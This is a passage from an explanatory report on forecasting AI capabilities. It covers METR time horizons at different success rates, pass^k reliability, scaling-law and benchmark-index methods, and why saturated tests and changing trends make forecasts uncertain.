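The failure rate is constant if s = 1 and declines during a task if s is below 1, so a model that has completed the first part is less likely to fail in the next. Estimates of s were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower s means better results on longer tasks and worse results on shorter ones, so the 80% and 99% horizons are shorter.

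The table applies these curves to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's public data and found a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, or about 11 hours. The fitted slope works out to 0.42 per doubling, flatter than the average of 0.6.

| Success rate | Logistic, fitted slope of 0.42 | Logistic, average slope of 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate, s = 0.6 |
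|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 h 4 min | 11 h 4 min | 11 h 4 min | 11 h 4 min |
| 80% | 1 h 8 min | 2 h 14 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 52 min | 1 h 41 min | 29 min |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3 min | 10 min | 34 seconds |

The fitted 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, much less than the third that a constant failure rate predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a similar gap in METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, with horizons of about 12 hours at 50% (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and 1.5 hours at 80% (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). The 80% horizon was therefore measured more precisely, probably because METR has more tasks that take people an hour or two than tasks that take them a day or more.

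Estimates of the 99% horizon range from 20 seconds to 10 minutes. In Ord's comparison, the declining-rate curve gave a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Tasks that a model always or never solves

A constant failure rate predicts too small a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, partly because it implies that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Some are much easier for a model than others, and combining them flattens the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common at every length, and the model has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard kind and 100 hours on the easy kind. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes. The 80% horizon is about one seventh of the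 50% horizon, although it is one third for each kind alone. On tasks of about 5 hours, the 50% success rate is an average of 97% on the easy kind and 3% on the hard kind.

METR found a similar pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. But six successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 61% would get them about 5% of the time.

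Two models with the same 50% success rate can be very different to use. If the failures are spread evenly, the user can't rely on the model for any task. If they are concentrated on certain tasks, the model is dependable on some and useless on others, but the user has to work out which tasks it can handle.

Variation between tasks also makes the 80% horizon harder to estimate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) calculates one horizon for a task of typical difficulty and another for a task picked at random. The second is shorter because, when a model already succeeds on most tasks, an unusually hard task lowers its chance of success more than an unusually easy one raises it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task but less than one minute for a random task, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

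Moss first argued that METR's method describes typical tasks and so overstates ability. METR researchers replied in the comments that they fit the curve to attempts at both easy and hard tasks, so it already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss then withdrew that part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR suspected that Moss's estimate was too low because Moss had treated guesses about how long tasks take humans like measured times, which makes difficulty look more varied than it is. The statistician's own analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

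### Repeated success on the same task

An average success rate cannot distinguish dependable tasks from gambles, but repeated attempts can. Pass^k is the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. Zhao traces the measure to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and deal with users. For a single task with success rate p,

pass^k = p^k

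so a model with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. From n attempts with c successes, evaluators can estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes. As with pass@k, they need to do this for each task before averaging.

The next table compares two imaginary models that both succeed in half their attempts. The first has a 50% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest.

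| Result | 50% chance on every task | Always, never and sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 94% | 65% |
| Four successes in four attempts | 6% | 35% |

Real agents have some of the second model's consistency. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who analyzed METR's data and found that all attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on four out of four attempts. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the model would need an 84% success rate on each attempt (0.84⁴ = 0.5), which would make the horizon almost seven times shorter with a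 slope of 0.6.

This consistency affects how quickly any particular task becomes dependable. Zhao models the success rate on a task as

success rate = e^(−z × (t / m)^c)

where z is the difficulty of that task compared with others of its length, m measures the model's ability, and c determines how quickly failure becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Requiring two successes squares the success rate, which doubles the exponent. Making every task 2^(1/c) times longer would have the same effect, so the distance between the curves for one success and two successes gives an estimate of c. By the same reasoning, Merlet Echavarría's figures for four successes correspond to a c of about 1.6.

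Suppose m doubles whenever the 50% horizon doubles, while the difficulty of each task stays the same. A task that a model completes half the time would then reach an 80% success rate after about one doubling and 99% after a little under four. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 4 and 14 months, half as long as the 8 and 28 months from the average curve. The average rises more slowly because models become reliable at different tasks at different times.

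This is a rough estimate. New models may improve far more on some tasks than on others, and nobody has tested the formula at success rates near 99%. Attempts that METR launches together may also share a problem, such as faulty infrastructure. That would make the model look more consistent than it is and make the estimate too optimistic.

Zhao's analysis also weakens the evidence that failure rates decline during a task. In the two-kinds example, the failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant on each task, and a rising rate can produce the same overall curve. When Zhao compared repeated attempts, no model showed a clear decline, and the results for five leading models were evidence against one. But METR's newer data no longer showed evidence against a decline on tasks with measured human completion times. A rising rate could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely,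 or that longer tasks are harder per minute of human work. To find out which, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm that followed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). He regards unreliability as the key problem with generative AI and argues that a graph of 50% success does not address it at all. Without data at 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether performance at those levels will keep improving. He also disagrees that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks, because it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% success and even more at 95%.

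In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before automating it is worthwhile. METR uses 50% mainly because it is the easiest rate to estimate well.

METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The 3/n rule gives the same number for showing that a failure rate is below 1%. METR's enlarged set has only 228 tasks across all lengths. The new tasks would have to be diverse because a narrow set might miss the kind that causes the model to fail. They would also have to be almost free of faults. If broken scoring software made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short,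 which makes them harder to design and time.

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. Because these trends are so similar, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The trends would match if the curve of success rate against task length kept the same slope as models improved, because it would then shift towards longer tasks without changing shape.

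But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the two measurements are not independent. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at any task.

The newest models in Zhao's data have flatter curves. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and a slope of 0.63, which puts its 80% horizon at about 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon 3.5 times as long, but its 80% horizon of 68 minutes was only 1.7 times as long. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex also had slopes below 0.5. These estimates are noisy, and the flattening may partly reflect a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models. But with Opus 4.6's slope, the 80% horizon would take 12 months to reach today's 50% horizon instead of 8, and the 99% horizon would take 39 months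 instead of 28.

Marcus is right that METR's graph contains no direct evidence about 99% success. The evidence at 80% is much better and shows a large improvement. In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. About a year later, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 68 minutes. The success rate on tasks of about an hour had risen from about 50% to about 80%, although METR had changed its task set in between. Ord estimated in 2025 that this step would take 14 months.

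### When 50% is enough

A 50% success rate can be very useful when somebody can recognise failures cheaply and then try again or do the work themselves. Let a be the cost of one attempt by the model, v the cost of checking it and H the cost of having a person do the task. If the model tries once and a person takes over after a failure, the average cost is a + v + (1 − p) × H. This is less than H when

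p > (a + v) / H

In Kwa and colleagues' data, more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of a person's pay for the same task, and the maintainers of METR's software took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a proposed change. If a change would take a maintainer 20 minutes to make, an attempt that costs a tenth as much is worthwhile when the success rate is above roughly 28%. For a 5-minute change, the success rate has to be above roughly 80%, because checking alone takes 3.5 minutes.

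Retrying may help less than a 50% success rate suggests. In the example where the model always solves some tasks, never solves others and sometimes solves the rest, four attempts per task complete 65% of the tasks, and unlimited attempts would complete at most 67%. Further attempts add cost for little gain, so it is better to stop after a few and give the unsolved tasks to a person or a stronger model.

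Occasional success can also be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. A forecast of this risk should therefore include tasks longer than the 50% horizon and use pass@k instead of the success rate on one attempt. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a model that completes month-long tasks only half the time could cause catastrophic harm.

A 50% success rate is too low when nobody can check the result in time or when a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account or a single error that alerts the defender to an intrusion. It is also too low for a job made up of many tasks with no checks between them, because one failure can ruin the whole job. Very few of METR's tasks penalize single mistakes, so its time horizons may overstate what a model can do in these situations.

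## Extending trends across released models and over time

To forecast when models will become reliable at a task, you need to know how fast they are improving. A developer can estimate this from its own small training runs. Everyone else has to use finished models that many companies trained in different ways, often without publishing how much compute they used. These models have public test scores and release dates, and forecasters have found several ways to extend the trends in this data. The results depend heavily on how forecasters measure capability, since the same models seem to improve steadily on some measures and explosively on others.

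### A few factors behind many benchmarks

A scaling law for one family of models is usually fitted to only three to five models, because developers release few sizes. Adding other families gives more data, but families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this problem by using test scores in place of compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying factors that would explain the differences between models.

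Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A single combination, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Adding a combination for mathematics and code and another for programming brought the total to about 97%.

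The method uses two formulas:

S = θ × log C + ν

score on the target task = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S is any of the three factors, and C is training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families because they describe how efficiently each family uses compute. The formula for the target task has the same constants for all families, so a forecaster can fit it to every model with known scores, including models whose compute is secret.

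Ruan and colleagues fitted the target-task formula to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. The formula often predicted where scores would climb, using models that did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. Having dozens of models also helped, because a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when there are only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute.

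The same approach predicted how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, based on models that scored more than 10% lower. These predictions relied heavily on programming ability. But the researchers held out only the top tenth of a short list of models, so they tested the predictions on very few models.

The best evidence comes from predictions made in advance. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fit. The predictions held up well, but they relied on the new models' scores on standard benchmarks, so somebody had to test each model first. The method uses those scores to predict how a model will do on a task nobody has tried it on. For a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster also has to predict the factors, either from planned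 compute within one family or from a trend over time. If a developer has trained on the benchmark questions, the factors will overstate the model's ability and the prediction for the new task will probably be too high.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Developers often adapt the same base model in many different ways, and the results vary widely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated how high a score models can reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve

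attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

that should lie above 98% of the models. The fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing the same distance above it, which pushes the curve up to the right height. Leaving 2% of models above the curve keeps a few freak results from determining it. At 10²⁴ operations, the attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

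To see whether these limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many new models scored above the curve, so the attainable score was rising even with compute held constant. Base models score close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics, so post-training has more room to improve scores in mathematics.

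An error of two points is substantial, since it can mean that 4% of models exceed the limit instead of 2%. The S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Each test covered only about three months ahead and excluded models with more compute than the earlier ones. The curves are therefore useful for judging what developers can achieve with amounts of compute already in use, but they have not yet been shown to predict the performance of a new generation of larger-scale models.

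### One scale for models and benchmarks

Comparing models over many years is harder, because tests saturate and the newest models may share no benchmarks with the oldest. The Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests through the models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The researchers searched for the values that together best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5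 2.65. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). A forecaster can use this to predict scores on a new benchmark. Suppose GPT-4.5 scores 20% and GPT-5 scores 50%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2.65, GPT-5's capability. GPT-4.5 is 0.56 units below that, and the log of its odds (1 to 4) is −1.39, so the slope is 1.39 / 0.56, or about 2.5. A year of progress at this rate would produce a model with a capability of 3.20, which would score σ(2.5 × 0.55), or about 80%.

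The calculation is much less dependable when every score is low. Suppose GPT-4.5 answers one question correctly on a harder 100-question test, and GPT-5 answers two. The same steps predict a score of about 8% after two years. If GPT-5 had answered four correctly, the prediction would be about 40%. Few models have done well enough on the newest benchmarks to show where the curve bends, so the index probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Forecasts for them would then tend to be too low.

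A single capability value also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on software repair and worse on a test of recognising places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The yearly trend also barely changed when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random.

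In their backtest, the researchers extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's results. They chose this date as a hard case because reasoning models were about to appear, and those models set every later record in the data. The small error is encouraging, but this is only one test of the index itself. Forecasting a particular benchmark would require a second step, which would add its own errors.

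The researchers also tested whether the index could detect a change in the rate of progress. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed. In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in about April 2024. Because false alarms were so common in the simulations, that result needs support from other evidence.

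### From release dates to agent scores

Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research and MATS applied their two-step method to the agent benchmarks SWE-Bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. The method predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. RE-Bench covers machine learning research, and a score of 1 on it equals the experts' baseline.

The researchers fitted the trend in Elo over time using only models that set a new record when released, because they wanted to forecast the best model at each date. They used every model to fit the curve relating Elo to benchmark score, because weaker models help to show its shape. They then made a low-elicitation forecast from 17 models run in a single simple scaffold, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best results from public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no comparable leaderboard, so its forecast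 relied on METR's results for eight models.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of reaching the target | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | Low: January 2028. High: March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 90% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Low: June 2027. High: December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 90% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | 1 |

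The choice of elicitation shifts the forecast SWE-Bench date by 22 months, about the width of the 95% range around the high-elicitation date. A forecast that doesn't account for how much effort people will put into the scaffold therefore omits one of the largest influences on that date. The high-elicitation trend is harder to interpret because the scaffold differs between models, so the curve reflects improvements in both models and scaffolds.

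The ranges come from refitting the curves 10,000 times to random selections of the same data. They account for the uncertainty from having few models, but not for the chance that the trend will change. Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low if developers found ways to use much more compute at inference, as reasoning models do. Their backtests used question-and-answer benchmarks, not agent tasks, and some covered only two months. The backtests therefore give good reason to choose this method over the alternatives, but little evidence of how accurate it would be a year ahead on agent tasks.

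### Predicting success from a task's demands

A model's average benchmark score gives little indication of which tasks it will fail. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, predicts whether a model will succeed at individual tasks. A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and specialised knowledge. The researchers compare these ratings with a tested model's successes and failures to find, for each demand, the level at which the tested model succeeds about half the time. They also train a classifier that uses an unseen task's ratings to predict whether the tested model will complete it.

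For example, a model might handle demands for scientific knowledge up to level 4 but for planning only up to level 2. It would probably fail at organising a complicated experiment even if it knew all the science. A forecaster could predict this without running the experiment, which is useful when the experiment is expensive or dangerous.

The method predicts how an existing model will do on new tasks. Forecasting a future model would also require extending a separate trend for each ability from few leading models. The profile would at least show which ability must improve before a task becomes feasible. But if a task depends on something that none of the 18 scales describes, the prediction could be wrong for every model.

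### METR's changing estimate of the pace

Forecasters can extend time horizons more directly, by plotting them against release dates without using a general measure in between. In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Its later estimates give a shorter doubling time, partly because newer models improved faster and partly because METR changed the tasks.

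METR's January 2026 revision showed how the choice of tasks affects the estimated trend. METR enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

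The old and new figures cover the same periods and mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the ratio between the two horizons from 26 to 61, which adds one and a quarter doublings to the same 29 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers them an improvement overall, but it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

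The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) from Kinniment and colleagues is longer than the 89 days in the January revision, but the two estimates cover different models and tasks, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. The table shows when, at each rate, the 12-hour horizon of the best public models in early 2026 would grow to a working month of 167 hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 12 hours to 167 hours |
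|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 24 months |
| Models since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16 months |
| Models since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 14 months |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast by more than a year. A long series has more data but gives weight to a period when developers trained models differently. A short series is more relevant if recent methods continue to drive progress, but it relies on a few models whose horizons are very uncertain.

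### Three curves through the same past

The shape of the curve matters even more. On a linear trend, the horizon grows by the same number of hours every year, while on an exponential trend it grows by the same factor. On a faster-than-exponential trend, the doubling time gets shorter.

In the next table, each curve starts at 12 hours. The linear and exponential curves also pass through the same point a year earlier. The exponential curve doubles every 3.6 months. The fastest curve's first doubling also takes 3.6 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

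| Date | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Start | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| One year later | 23 hours | 120 hours | 170 hours |
| Two years later | 34 hours | 1,200 hours | 17,000 hours |

A year before the start, the curves differ by a factor of 1.5, which is well within the uncertainty of a single horizon, but two years after the start they differ by a factor of almost 500. The fastest curve becomes infinite at three years, so it can't stay accurate that long, but it could still describe the first year or two.

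Older data helps rule out some trends, such as linear growth in hours, which does not fit the whole record because horizons have grown from seconds to hours. A steady exponential is much harder to distinguish from one that sped up in 2024 or one that is accelerating gradually. Moss reanalyzed METR's data and concluded that it could not distinguish between such trajectories. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same points, which showed that even a plateau could match them.

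A forecaster needs a reason beyond the fit to expect a trend to continue, speed up or slow down. Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete is plausible if developers keep increasing compute and improving their methods at a steady rate. Doublings might get faster if AI speeds up AI research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found signs of this at Anthropic. They might also get faster if a model that can manage a two-week project needs few new skills to manage a four-week one. Limits on chips, money or training data could slow them.

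"Linear" and "exponential" can also describe the same progress on different scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates its capability values to time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives about 180 minutes for GPT-5, between METR's old and new estimates. A steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year means the horizon doubles roughly every four months, so a trend that is a straight line on a chart of the index becomes an exponential curve on a chart of horizons in hours.

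### Can anyone measure the speed of AI progress?

A forecaster can determine which of the two charts shows the true rate of progress only if capability is measured on an interval scale, where one unit always represents the same amount of ability, just as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades, a higher value is better but the steps may be unequal. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is more capable than another, but a forecaster needs equal steps to say that progress has doubled in speed or is slowing down. There is a strong case that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The psychologist Joel Michell has made a similar objection to treating mental test scores as quantities.

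Equal gains in a benchmark score don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability, since an improvement from 10% to 20% may take far more or far less new ability than one from 80% to 90%. Equal gains in Elo rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, but they don't measure ability on other scales. A 400-point lead means that users are ten times as likely to prefer one model's answer as the other's, not that the model is ten times better at writing software.

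The size of a step on a capability index depends on the curve that researchers assume between capability and benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an S-curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as one unit and a rise from 73% to 88% as another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the second rise only about two thirds as large as the first. The two versions fitted the scores almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either. The broad trend may look similar with both, but a claim about exactly how much it sped up depends on which curve is used.

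Time horizons are measured in real units, but an hour of human work need not represent a fixed amount of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours in METR's revised data, and METR's later estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, is about 12 hours. That gain of about seven hours is larger than all previous AI progress measured in hours, but it is only slightly more than one doubling, and an improvement from one minute to two is also one doubling. The time people need for a task also varies greatly with skill. A mathematician may need ten minutes for a problem that would take a beginner weeks of study, yet few people would describe the mathematician as a thousand times more able. If human times rise exponentially as tasks get harder, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability.

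This also complicates the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Both the index and time horizons show a faster trend from about then, but part of that acceleration could come from the tests, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it seems. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and long reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and tests that separate those models sharply could exaggerate the differences between them. METR's task set also combines very short tasks with much longer ones, so its trend could bend where models move from one kind to the other.

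Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, did not accelerate, although only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. These results fit a real speed-up in the skills that developers trained for, but they also fit a measurement effect, because many of the new tests measure those same skills.

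Questions about particular results avoid much of the problem. A forecaster can ask when a model will repair 90% of the programs in SWE-Bench Verified with a given scaffold, what share of a fixed set of eight-hour tasks it will complete, or how much each success will cost. Stretching or squeezing the capability scale does not change the answers, but it can change the forecast, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The forecaster can use backtests to find which scale has given the most accurate predictions, without knowing which one has equal steps. The trend line from September 2024, for instance, turned out to be too low, and that remains true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

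## What breaks an extrapolated trend

A trend that has held for years can still produce wrong forecasts. Developers can improve models in ways that the horizontal axis does not record, which makes forecasts too low. The pace of progress can also change, and forecasts will be too low if it speeds up. Test tasks can differ from the work people want done, which makes forecasts of practical usefulness too high. Tests can also run out of hard tasks, which mostly makes measurements less certain but can also hide progress and make forecasts too low.

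### Tests that run out of hard tasks

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The table shows how often three imaginary models would succeed at tasks of different lengths, calculated from METR's logistic curve with its average slope of 0.6.

| Task length | Model with a 16-hour horizon | Model with a 32-hour horizon | Model with a 64-hour horizon |
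|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 35% | 50% |

One-hour tasks barely distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 64-hour horizon, because their success rates differ by only five or six percentage points. Tasks of 16 hours distinguish them better, but only if there are enough of them. On ten such tasks, the first model would usually complete three to seven and the second six to nine, so a result of six or seven fits both. Repeating the attempts helps little, since models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others.

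*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models take more than a year to get from the bottom of that range to the top. The lower limit is more certain than the upper one, because a model with a two-hour horizon would have failed many more of METR's medium-length tasks. Only very hard tasks can rule out a very long horizon.

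METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, just before it tested Opus 4.6. When it announced the enlarged set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR already acknowledged that the set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described the set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

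Nobody could properly check forecasts for Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post published soon after Anthropic announced the model, converted the model's score on a capability index into a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's tests gave about 16 hours, the point where its measurements stop being reliable. The forecast may have been far too high, or the tests may have been too short to show the model's full ability. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, which suggests that the tests' limits explain at least part of the gap.

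Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each, would take more than 3,200 hours of human time and cost over a million dollars. Models also improve while the tasks are being built. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months, so evaluators who need half a year to build a task set have to design it for models well beyond those they can test when they begin.

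METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. For those tasks, the time a person needs may no longer be a good measure of difficulty.

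The update also includes open-ended tasks that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and another in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks leave room for improvement, but they need human judges, and forecasters cannot draw a trend from a task on which every model scores zero or every model succeeds.

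Human completion times also become less certain as tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28–47%. Another possible bias remains untested because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they will finish faster than typical professionals would, so those tasks will look shorter than they are and the estimated growth in horizons will be too slow.

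Without hard tests, developers have to rely on weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, written when models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey can't saturate as those tests did, but 16 opinions are a poor basis for a trend, especially if people's expectations change as models improve.

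### Improvements that the horizontal axis leaves out

A forecast based on training compute leaves out gains from post-training, better tools and longer reasoning. If developers find more of these improvements than in the past, new models will perform above the trend line.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues measured these gains by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than five on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than twenty. A developer who tripled training compute and added a technique with a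 gain of five would get a model that performed, on that task, as if its training compute had grown fifteenfold.

Those figures predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) measures the later gains as a change in the trend over time instead of converting them to compute. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: Epoch's index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML. It backtests each curve by adding one model at a time and scoring the predictions for the following six months.

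On every measure except WeirdML, the most accurate predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test cannot fix the exact rate. (The time horizons were on a logarithmic scale.)

Epoch could not separate the effects of reasoning from those of other changes. Within a few months, developers began using more compute at inference, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, so two forecasters could reach different conclusions about the same models because only one used a test that allowed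 tools.

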